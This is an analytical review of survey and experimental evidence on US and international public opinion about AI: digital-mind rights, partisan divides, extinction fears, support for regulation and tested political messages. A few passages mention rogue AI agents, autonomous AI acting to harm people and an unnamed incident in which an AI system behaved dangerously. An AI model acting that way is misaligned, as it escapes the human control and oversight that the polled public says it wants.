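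In 2025, Caviola and Saad asked experts how likely it is that the rights of digital minds will become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics within ten years of the first digital mind's creation. Fifty of the 67 experts answered, and their median estimate was 37.5%. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of the estimates spanning nearly 60 percentage points.

The forecast is also conditional on the first digital mind being a machine-learning system and existing by 2040. The experts' median probability of any digital mind by 2040 was 40%, so the chance that one exists by then and the forecast comes true is roughly 15% (0.4 × 0.375). This excludes any fight over systems that only seem conscious, which could start much sooner.

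Experts who expected digital minds to become a major political issue pointed out that, unlike animals, digital minds could campaign for themselves. Their median estimate was an 80% chance that, within ten years of the first digital mind, at least 10,000 would be persistently demanding legal protection. Experts who doubted this would become a major issue expected voters to put human problems first and companies to train AI not to make such claims.

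The bills suggest another way the parties could split over AI. Environmentalists and conservatives already disagree about whether rivers should have rights, and several states have now grouped AI with rivers in bills against legal personhood. A Democrat who voted against such a bill because of its effect on rivers would also be voting against its ban on AI personhood, and opponents could describe that vote as support for robot rights. Once prominent leaders took opposite sides, voters could adopt the position of their own party's leaders.

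### Loyalties that cross party lines

Religion could keep opinion from splitting cleanly along party lines. The belief that only humans bear God's image is common among white evangelicals, who mostly vote Republican, but also among Black Protestants, who mostly vote Democratic. If the debate centered on the soul, Democratic leaders who supported AI rights would risk offending some of their most loyal voters.

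The technology industry also has conflicting interests. Caviola noted in an earlier essay that companies stand to gain trillions of dollars from owning AI workers, which they would lose if the AIs owned themselves. But some critics suspect companies of encouraging uncertainty about AI consciousness to escape oversight. The firms also disagree with one another. Anthropic has begun to study the welfare of its models, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, has called such research "premature, and frankly dangerous".

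This association with the industry may also discourage the left. Caviola and Saad report a suggestion that left-wing campaigners might eventually adopt the cause but hesitate at first because they distrust technology companies. Someone who regards chatbots as overhyped autocomplete is likely to see concern for AI welfare as more marketing, and could vote with religious conservatives against legal protection.

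Emotional attachment to AI is harder to link to political identity. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten US adults used chatbots for emotional support in February 2026, and Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at almost the same rate. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) surveyed 353 people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. Of these, 38% thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, 8% thought they should eventually have rights similar to humans', and 34% thought no AI should have any rights. People who already think of AI as someone may be more inclined to confide in it, so these figures don't show that confiding in a chatbot makes people favour rights for AI.

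People's attachment to AIs may not help most of them. Caviola compares companion chatbots to pets, and AI systems that work out of sight to animals in factory farms. Voters in both parties might want protection for companion chatbots and pay little attention to the other systems.

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes a possible three-sided "culture war" in which some people want rights for AI, others insist that it is a tool, and others want it banned because they think it is conscious. In a two-party system, at least one of these camps would probably have to ally with people who disagree with it about consciousness.

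### Ways to live with the disagreement

In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, a Google DeepMind paper, Bales and Gabriel (2026) propose continuing public deliberation as the main remedy for disagreement about AI minds. They hope it will produce "overlapping consensus", in which people back the same policy for different reasons. For example, people who think AI may soon suffer and people who find the idea ridiculous could both support a rule against chatbots that falsely claim to have feelings. The first group would want to know which systems need care, and the second would want to protect lonely users. Where no such policy exists, a compromise could give each side something.

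Caviola's chapter lists four strategies: better coordination among experts, a better-informed public debate, AI designs that do not add to moral confusion, and ways of making decisions that don't depend entirely on whether AI is conscious. The last is the most useful for avoiding a party fight. A legislature could make companies liable for what their systems do without taking a position on sentience, and many sponsors of the personhood bills say they want that liability.

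Bales and Gabriel concede that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, and they see mutual respect and "democratic hope" as ways to support it. DeepMind has a commercial stake in how societies answer the question, though Bales and Gabriel's proposal does not favour either answer. Legislatures may act before such deliberation takes place. The Oklahoma House passed its bill six weeks after the first committee vote.

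## Who thinks AI is dangerous, and who wants rules

Few pollsters ask whether AI deserves legal protection, but many ask whether it is a danger to people. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey from April 2025 in which 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed that AI will threaten the future of humanity. In a poll of 1,000 people, a seven-point gap could arise by chance. If the gap was real, it reversed the pattern in the AIMS surveys of 2021 and 2023, in which conservatives felt more threatened than liberals.

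### How wording changes the answer

Polls about whether AI could end humanity find very different levels of worry. YouGov has asked about it in several ways since 2023, when results appeared in *Poll: Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) each use another version of the question.

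| Poll | Belief | Share who hold it |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% of adults |
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% of Democrats, 53% of Republicans |
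| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 46% of Democrats, 37% of Republicans |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% of registered voters |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22% of adults |

The 2026 polls alone range from 73% to 22%, a difference of 51 points. The largest party gap in the table is 9 points.

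Much of the range probably comes from how likely a disaster has to be before someone says yes. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can agree that AI could threaten human survival, but can't call extinction likely. Asking how concerned people are about extinction also mixes up how probable they think it is with how bad it would be, as a commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed out. Two people who put the chance at one in a thousand could answer "very concerned" and "not at all concerned".

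Some of the difference may be a real change of opinion. Quinnipiac polled six months after YouGov's March survey and soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents. YouGov (2025) had also found that concern about AI ending the human race was rising during 2025.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's survey allows a cleaner comparison, because the same 2,519 people answered every version of the question in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. When the question was about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, instead of AI in general, the figure for society fell to 40.3%. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about the risk to society, with 48.7% and 47.0% rating it high. The gap was wider by age, at 57.4%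 of people aged 18 to 25 and 44.1% of those aged 65 and over.

In October 2025, the parties agreed both that AI is risky and about how serious the risk is. But in YouGov's poll of September 2026, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious. Both measures count only the most worried people, so the strength of the wording cannot explain why the gap is so much wider in one survey. The difference may come from the surveys' different questions and panels, or from the 11 months between them, since opinion on the pace of AI changed considerably during 2026.

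### Too fast for whom?

Three polls from 2026 asked whether AI is advancing too quickly.

| Poll | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 77% | 68% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 71% | 66% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 76% | 54% |

The AP-NORC figures come from a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The other rows come from YouGov (2026) and a YouGov poll three weeks later.

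Worry appeared to fall during May mostly because the answer options differed between the two polls. The shares for too fast, about right and too slow add up to 100% in the first poll but 88% in the second, where the other 12% took no position. Among people who did take one, 74% said too fast, slightly more than in early May. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February, when 16% were unsure, which is 75% of those who took a position.

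With this adjustment, the figures in the table are about 77%, 77% and 76% for Democrats, and about 68%, 69% and 54% for Republicans. The gap seems to have widened because Republicans became less worried about the pace of AI. The 12-point gap in YouGov's July poll falls between the others.

Republicans taking cues from Trump could explain the drop. By September, leaders of the companies building the most powerful models were calling for a slowdown, and Trump had rejected the idea because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But part of the drop may reflect differences between the polls' panels, since AP-NORC recruits by random sampling and YouGov uses volunteers. If Republicans were following Trump, many did so only in part, since a majority still thought AI was developing too fast.

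### Danger that few people vote on

People can believe that AI is dangerous without making it a priority. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two priorities. Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and prioritised AI, or roughly one in 14 of the 27% who expected it. Among everyone else, about one in 18 prioritised AI (4% of voters out of 73%). Rounding makes both rates rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made voters only slightly more likely to prioritise AI.

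The headline goes too far in saying these voters "don't care." They could choose only two issues, and someone who expects a catastrophe in 50 years may reasonably put this month's rent first. Others may say "likely" in a survey without having thought much about it. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. For most industries, voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far.

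Jain compared AI to abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. The comparison is limited because most voters already knew which party to blame over abortion. On AI, 23% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted the Democrats to do a better job, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from the same month, gives the Democrats a significant advantage among voters. The Democrats may have that advantage, but it did not appear in the AP-NORC poll, where people could choose "neither".

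An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 also found that AI was not clearly one party's issue. Asked whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would have handled various issues better, 24% said the two would have done about the same on AI, compared with 7% on immigration, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

### Support for rules in the United States

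Majorities in both parties want more regulation, but Democratic majorities are larger. In the April 2025 survey, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. Eichen and colleagues found that party had no significant effect once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. This is consistent with the 12-point gap, because controlling for ideology removes some of the difference that party could have explained.

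The gap in the Annenberg survey was twice as wide, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying the government had done too little. ScienceBlog describes the partisan gap on AI regulation as shrinking "to almost nothing", which these figures contradict. Unlike support for strict regulation, "too little" is partly a judgment of the Trump administration, which gives Democrats an extra reason to choose it.

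Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

### Seven countries compared

Lundgren and Tallberg provide the broadest test of whether ideology or fear explains support for rules. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata questioned at least 2,000 adults in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recruited them online, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was above the midpoint of 4 in every country. It was lowest in India (4.77) and highest in China (5.59), and was 5.40 in the United States.

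The political scientists then estimated how much each trait was associated with support, holding the other traits and the country constant. They measured perceived risk by asking whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society. To measure ideology, they averaged answers on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibility for people's welfare, then sorted people into left, centre and right.

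| Comparison | Difference in support (points on the 1–7 scale) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a risk, compared with an opportunity | +0.63 | ±0.15 |
| Left, compared with centre | +0.09 | ±0.11 |
| Right, compared with centre | −0.04 | ±0.13 |
| High trust in government, compared with low | +0.12 | ±0.15 |
| High education, compared with low | +0.66 | ±0.14 |
| Aged 65 or over, compared with 18 to 34 | +0.60 | ±0.15 |

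Support differs between left and right by an estimated 0.13 points, about a fifth of the difference between people who see risk and people who see opportunity. Education and age matter about as much as perceived risk. All the traits together, including country, account for 15% of the variation in support.

However, support for regulation does not rise steadily with fear of AI. People who placed themselves exactly between opportunity and risk were 0.21 points less supportive of regulation than those who saw AI as an opportunity. Some people in this middle group may have no firm opinion about AI and choose the middle of every scale.

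The ideology estimate also holds perceived risk constant, so it leaves out any influence politics has on how risky people think AI is. The ideology measure covers only economic views, so it is weak evidence about party loyalty.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment that partly avoids this problem. Each participant compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. A computer randomly chose three features of each proposal:

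- whether it aimed to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation
- whether governments or technology firms would write it
- whether it would apply nationally or internationally

Participants chose one proposal from each pair.

People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. Government authorship and international scope each added 2.9 points. A proposal with all three features would win about 59% of the time, and one with none about 41%. Lundgren and Tallberg liken the first to the EU's AI Act and the second to current American policy.

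People who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly. Left-wing and right-wing people made similar choices, although the researchers had predicted that left-wing people would be keener on rules written by the government. Well-off, highly educated professionals cared less about safety than people with none of those advantages, by 8.5 points. This could matter if the people who write rules are mostly well-off, highly educated professionals.

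The safety option mentioned "AI harms", which may itself have prompted worry and exaggerated the results, although participants had first read a balanced account of benefits and risks. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, which could have blurred the results, but excluding them hardly changed the findings.

The safety proposals also didn't mention any downside. When Quinnipiac asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% of American adults still said yes.

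### Politics among Germans who see a risk

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, found a larger role for politics. They analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Nine in ten wanted legal requirements for AI. The share was 94% among those intending to vote left, 88% among those intending to vote right and 84% among the rest, such as non-voters.

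They used a Bayesian network, a diagram that a computer builds from the data to show which answers help predict which others. A direct link between two answers means that one still helps predict the other once the rest are known. Among people who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, voting intention had a direct link to support for legal requirements. Among those who saw AI as an opportunity, or as both, there was no such link, and support depended only on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

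There is only weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that people who see AI as a risk think about regulation more politically, while optimists judge it more by its content. Among people who saw a risk, 95% of left-wing voters and 87% of right-wing voters wanted legal requirements, a gap of 8 points. The gap in the whole sample was 7 points, which implies a gap of roughly 4 points among the people who saw only an opportunity. That group had only about 550 people, so the difference between 4 and 8 points could easily be chance.

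The size of the political effect is also uncertain. Cremaschi and colleagues report that voting intention explains 13.4% of the variation in support, but by their own percentages it could explain about 3% at most. Support was 90% overall and ranged from 84% to 94% across voting groups.

Seeing AI as a risk was one of the strongest predictors of support for rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's data, but it had no direct link to support in the German data. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in how people were asked about support. When nine in ten people say yes, a yes-or-no question cannot separate mild from strong support, but a seven-point scale can. About 70% of the German respondents feared that AI would become uncontrollable, and those who strongly feared this were more likely to call the EU's rules too weak. Fear may therefore affect how strict people want the law to be more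 than whether they want one.

### Which danger, and whose rules

People who agree that AI is dangerous may disagree about what the danger is. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. These fears call for different laws. Someone worried about criminals might want companies to check who their customers are, while someone worried about agents might want tests before a model's release and limits on what it can do on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about models acting on their own to harm people, so many probably fear both.

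In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both, and on promoting innovation. But Democrats were more likely to prioritise limiting environmental harm, and Republicans were more likely to prioritise economic growth and competition with countries such as China.

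Democrats and Republicans can also agree on a goal but differ in how urgent they find it. They gave similar answers on protecting workers, but 50% of employed Democrats in the Annenberg survey worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans.

Competition with China could divide people who all want AI to be safe. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. The other two in ten preferred speed, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to do so. A politician who argues that every safety rule helps China therefore starts with a small base of support, drawn more from Republicans than Democrats.

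People also disagree about who should oversee AI. Fox News found that 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to do it, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The three government options add up to 61%, and a little over half of that group chose Congress or the president. This is consistent with the Annenberg survey, in which 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead.

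Support is highest when a question names no regulator. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important to establish "guardrails", and few people would object to "independent" standards. When the UMass researchers asked about strict regulation by the government, support was 58%. The UMass question also specified strict rules, and the polls were 17 months apart, so naming the government cannot explain the whole gap. But the choice of regulator can matter a great deal. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted the government to write new rules but thought that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

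Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government did not predict whether people wanted AI regulation, but those who trusted government more had a stronger preference for governments, rather than technology firms, to write the rules. In the United States, Republicans came to trust government more than Democrats did after Trump returned to office, reversing the earlier pattern. If the same relationship between trust and preference holds among Americans, the next change of president could change which voters are willing to let the federal government write the rules, even if most still want rules.

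## Two tests of political messages about AI

Most Americans in both parties want rules for AI, but few rank it among their top issues, so politicians and campaigners have reason to look for persuasive messages. Researchers have tested such messages in two different ways. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues showed thousands of people in three countries a politician's statement about AI and compared their answers with those of people who had read nothing. In summer 2026, an American message-testing firm played scripts about AI risk to small groups of liberals and conservatives and recorded their reactions second by second.

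### A speech by a politician of no party

Battiston and colleagues recruited 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy through an online survey company between 10 October and 4 November 2024, just before Trump's second election victory. They randomly assigned each person either to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, or to join a control group of 3,304 people who read nothing.

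Each statement was a short speech by an invented politician. The optimistic speaker predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised not to let "misplaced fears" stop technological progress. The pessimistic speaker predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and riches for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speaker called the future uncertain and made both promises. No speech mentioned extinction, crime or war, so the experiment tests only economic arguments. Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing.

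They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and wrote down two reasons. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention. The table shows each speech's effect in percentage points, relative to the control group and adjusted for traits such as age, education and occupation.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
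|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 |

The results in the first two columns are what a politician would want. The optimistic speech also made people 8.3 points more likely to give a pro-market argument, but its effect on demand for intervention is fragile. Without adjusting for personal traits, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the effect shrank to 1.5 points when the researchers left out people who failed an attention check. The effects of the other two speeches held up.

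The results also varied by country more than the averages suggest.

| Effect on demand for intervention | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −5.7 | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Balanced | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.3 | +2.7 | +10.8 |

The margin of error on each figure is about 4 points, so none of the German effects is distinguishable from zero. Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences between countries, but by their estimates the pessimistic speech moved Italians 8 points more than Germans, with a margin of error of about 6 points on that difference.

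Wanting politicians to act did not lead people to favor any particular policy. Participants could choose any number of nine policies, and reading any speech, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on large technology companies. Perhaps thinking about AI for a few minutes made people support more policies in general. A tax on robots was an exception, with more support among people who had read the pessimistic speech than among those who had read the optimistic one.

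None of these effects seems to have lasted. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed on whether politicians should intervene. If this smaller sample was split between the groups in the same proportions, it could distinguish a gap of about 5 points from chance, so the second survey would probably have detected the full 6.7-point effect but might have missed one half that size. The researchers also point out that Trump's election and the fall of the German government came between the two surveys.

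### Saying yes and signing

The petitions were on Change.org, and each repeated the argument of one of the speeches. Participants could choose one petition or none. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign, with 17% choosing the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one.

Across the whole sample, 43% said they would sign. At the end of the survey they could follow a link to their chosen petition, and about 320 people signed, or 3% of all participants and about one in 15 of those who had said they would. The survey company had not let the researchers put the link next to the question, so some people may have lost interest before they reached it. Others may have been willing to say yes in an anonymous survey but not to sign in public, although the researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that nobody would feel exposed. Among those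 who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues calculate that if the whole American population signed at the same rate, the petition would get 6.8 million signatures. Reaching that number would require showing the petition to every American at the end of a 15-minute survey about AI.

The gap between 43% and 3% matters for the main result because the researchers could not match signatures on the website to the speeches people had read. The drops of 3.0 and 3.5 points are therefore drops in the share of people who said they would sign. If one in 15 of the people put off by the optimistic speech would really have signed, it lowered actual signing by about 0.2 points.

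According to the paper's title, politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. The optimistic and balanced speeches did have this effect, but the drop is clear only in the United States, where each cut willingness to sign by 5.1 points. The pessimistic speech made no detectable difference overall, but it raised willingness by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people outside work and education. Those two groups overlap, and the researchers looked at a dozen subgroups, so one or two such results could be luck. A campaigner against AI could reasonably conclude that pessimistic messages win agreement without losing signatures or gaining many.

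*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk about AI risk, is more hopeful about mobilisation. It cites evidence that campaigns to raise an issue's salience put civil rights, climate change and gun rights on the political agenda. The two positions are compatible because those campaigns lasted for years and had organisations behind them, while participants in the experiment read three paragraphs attributed to a fictional politician.

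### Fewer extremes or fewer optimists?

Battiston and colleagues also conclude that the speeches reduced polarisation. They measured it by multiplying the share of optimists by the share of pessimists and then by four. This index is 1 if half the people are on each side and 0 if one side is empty. Before reading anything, about 16% of the participants who had a view were optimistic and 52% pessimistic, which gives 0.33 (4 × 0.16 × 0.52). Among people who signed in public, the shares were 12% and 36%, which gives 0.17. In the survey itself, compared with the control group, the balanced speech lowered the index by 0.095 and the optimistic speech by 0.037, while the pessimistic speech raised it by 0.013.

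This index can fall for reasons that most people would not call depolarisation. Optimists are the smaller side, so losing some of them lowers the index even if the pessimists stay where they are. The balanced speech did roughly this. It cut support for the optimistic petition by 3.4 points, while the 1.4-point drop for the pessimistic one could be chance. The index also does not measure party differences. It would be the same if every optimist were a Republican and every pessimist a Democrat as it would be if both parties had the same mixture, so a party gap could open while the index fell.

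The evidence on who changed their minds is more persuasive. The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the other two speeches raised worry about jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic. If people had been engaging in motivated reasoning, they should have resisted the speeches they disagreed with. Part of the pattern may come from the yes-or-no question, because pessimists who already wanted politicians to act could not report wanting it more after a gloomy speech.

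The researchers use these results to explain why party leaders have said so little about AI. They searched leaders' Facebook posts since 2020 and the latest party programmes in the three countries, and found very little about AI and automation in either. Parties gain from issues that divide voters and bring out their own supporters. In this experiment, AI speeches pushed people towards the middle and left some less willing to act. Nobody yet knows which voters will gain or lose from the technology either, so politicians wait. Dolan reports a very different warning, based on Borwein and colleagues' survey of Americans and Canadians, that politicians could easily exploit existing divisions over AI and jobs.

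### Adding the party's name

Battiston and colleagues gave their invented politician no party so that participants wouldn't mistake the speech for a real leader's. They seem to have kept partisanship out altogether, since 84% of participants said the survey had no political slant and the rest split evenly between seeing a left-wing and a right-wing one. The speeches had much the same effect on people on the left, in the centre and on the right.

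Because the experiment named no party, it tests arguments well but doesn't test whether people take cues from parties. A speech that moves people on the left and right the same way when they don't know who wrote it might move them in opposite directions if the speaker were Trump. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment also named no parties, though its proposals named governments and technology firms as rule-makers.

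A proper test of cue-taking keeps the policy the same and randomly changes who supports it. In two experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) told Americans about an imaginary free trade agreement and randomly varied which party supported it and which opposed it. People supported the agreement significantly less when their own party opposed it or the other party backed it.

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment on AI that tells some people a leader such as Trump backs a policy and leaves the name out for others. Wang's trial, which was due to finish in November 2026, varies which identity participants have in mind, not who supports the policy. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 people in which a chatbot was less able to talk people out of a misconception if they had first read that it was politically biased.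 This hints at what a leader's name could do, but the cue was about the chatbot delivering the message, not about who backed a policy.

One experiment does attach a party to AI policies. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has publicly opposed pre-emption. Part of the sample was national, and the rest came from Michigan and five Republican states. Each participant imagined that either the Republican or the Democratic candidate in their district had taken one of three positions:

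- making AI companies liable for harm to children
- limiting states' power to regulate AI
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres

Participants then said whether the candidate's position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties, particularly among their own party's voters. That is unsurprising, since about 80% of the sample wanted Congress to impose such liability. Democrats reacted badly to support for faster permits, while Republicans were roughly neutral.

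In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who supported pre-emption lost favour even with Republican-leaning voters. In the states where he did worst, supporting it made them more popular with Republican-leaning voters. This gain does not fit Toscano and Stone's claim that no pro-AI position wins votes for elected officials.

The comparison between states is also imprecise. The question had six versions, one for each combination of two parties and three positions. Splitting the answers by three groups of states and two kinds of voter leaves 36 groups of about 170 people on average, and probably fewer in Democratic states, because the survey recruited extra people mostly from Republican ones. The margin of error on each group's net score is around 10 points. People are also poor judges of what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge. A loyal Republican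 may say a position makes her "more likely" to vote for a candidate she would have supported anyway.

This experiment measures how a candidate's position on AI changes people's view of the candidate. Cue-taking is the reverse effect, in which the candidate's party changes people's view of the position, so even perfect data from this experiment would not measure it. The researchers could have tested cue-taking with the same materials by asking participants afterwards whether they supported the policy themselves.

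The same survey included a test that took names away. Participants read statements by five well-known people without learning who had made them.

| Who said it | What the statement said | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must develop moral discernment as part of their work | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and installs a rich elite | 44% |
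| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | America must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Andreessen's statement divided people most evenly, with 31% disagreeing. Only 18% disagreed with Altman's claim about science, so people objected less to enthusiasm for AI when it promised cures and discoveries than when it presented AI as a duty. The Pope's lead is harder to interpret, because few people are against moral discernment. The anonymous version would make a good control group for a cue-taking experiment in which the other half of the participants saw the speakers' names. Differences between the groups in Republicans' agreement with Sacks and Democrats' agreement with Hawley would show how much the speaker matters.

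Parties also test messages, but to find ones that help their own side. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found in January 2026 that 39% of Americans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 18% were optimistic. AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues in importance, but its importance had risen more than any other issue's in the past year. The firm was looking for messages that help Democrats, as ITIF complained. Such a message may win votes by annoying Republicans, so a campaigner who needs support from both parties would choose a different one.

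### Dial tests with liberals and conservatives

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to find a message for both conservatives and liberals. The firm ran two rounds of groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The summary doesn't name a client, but it calls the case for regulation the "pro-safety" script and the case against it the "opposition" script, so whoever paid for the work probably wanted regulation.

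In a dial test, people listen to a message while turning a dial between 0 and 100 to show how much they agree with it or like it. The software reads every dial once a second and averages the group. The moderator notes the average at the end of each sentence, looks for sudden rises and falls, and then asks the group about them, sometimes replaying the recording with the scores on the screen. Engagious' *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group* argues that this works better than asking people afterwards what they remember, and that the dials keep one loud participant from swaying the rest. Engagious has run its dial tests online since 2020, so it can put people from different regions in one group. Academic researchers also use the method, and Lawson et al. (2020) say in *Do touch that dial* that it reduces the problem of flawed recall.

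The arguments that worked with all four groups came in this order:

1. Problems people already see, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and threats to privacy.
2. A recent, real incident in which an AI system behaved dangerously.
3. Future dangers, including people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI that becomes a threat by itself.
4. Six specific government measures.

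The measures were Department of Energy tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. In the first round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) similarly reports that voters in both parties chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative its poll offered. The institute campaigns for such standards, but its result matches most other polls.

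Other evidence also supports starting with problems close to home. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that near-term harms raised concern more than extinction did. CFG, a European think tank that was one of the organisations behind the paper, suggests in *AI risk communication for public mobilization* that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate growth that keeps accelerating, and cannot relate to a story about the end of humanity.

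The first version of the script described no incident and argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned of it. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This is a little surprising because Republicans think better of AI companies than Democrats do, and Musk had worked for Trump. The groups heard the three names together, so the test cannot show whether conservatives distrusted one of them, all of them or the idea of a catastrophe.

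For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the incident, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and several mentioned films such as *The Terminator*. Conservatives then grudgingly accepted regulation, but they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried instead that companies would flout the rules or officials would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

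Conservatives also worried more about China. Some of the men feared that America would restrict itself while China did not, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Participants did not believe the opposition script's claims about longer lives, more food and a booming economy, or its claim that AI would solve the energy problem it creates. They also did not want AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for their children.

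Other messages failed for reasons a poll might have missed. The message that AI makes people dumber did not work because those who used AI did not think it had made them dumber, though they worried about its effect on children. The claim that AI is "dehumanizing" did better, slightly more so with liberals.

### Why the dials cannot measure an effect

Engagious says that the incident had a "sizable persuasive effect". That may well be true, but the size of the effect can't be determined from these groups. Between the rounds, the firm also replaced the claim about dumber people with the one about dehumanisation and added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have raised the scores, as could the news in the two weeks between the rounds. If the second round used new people, they may have been easier to persuade, and if it used the same people, they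 had already heard much of the argument.

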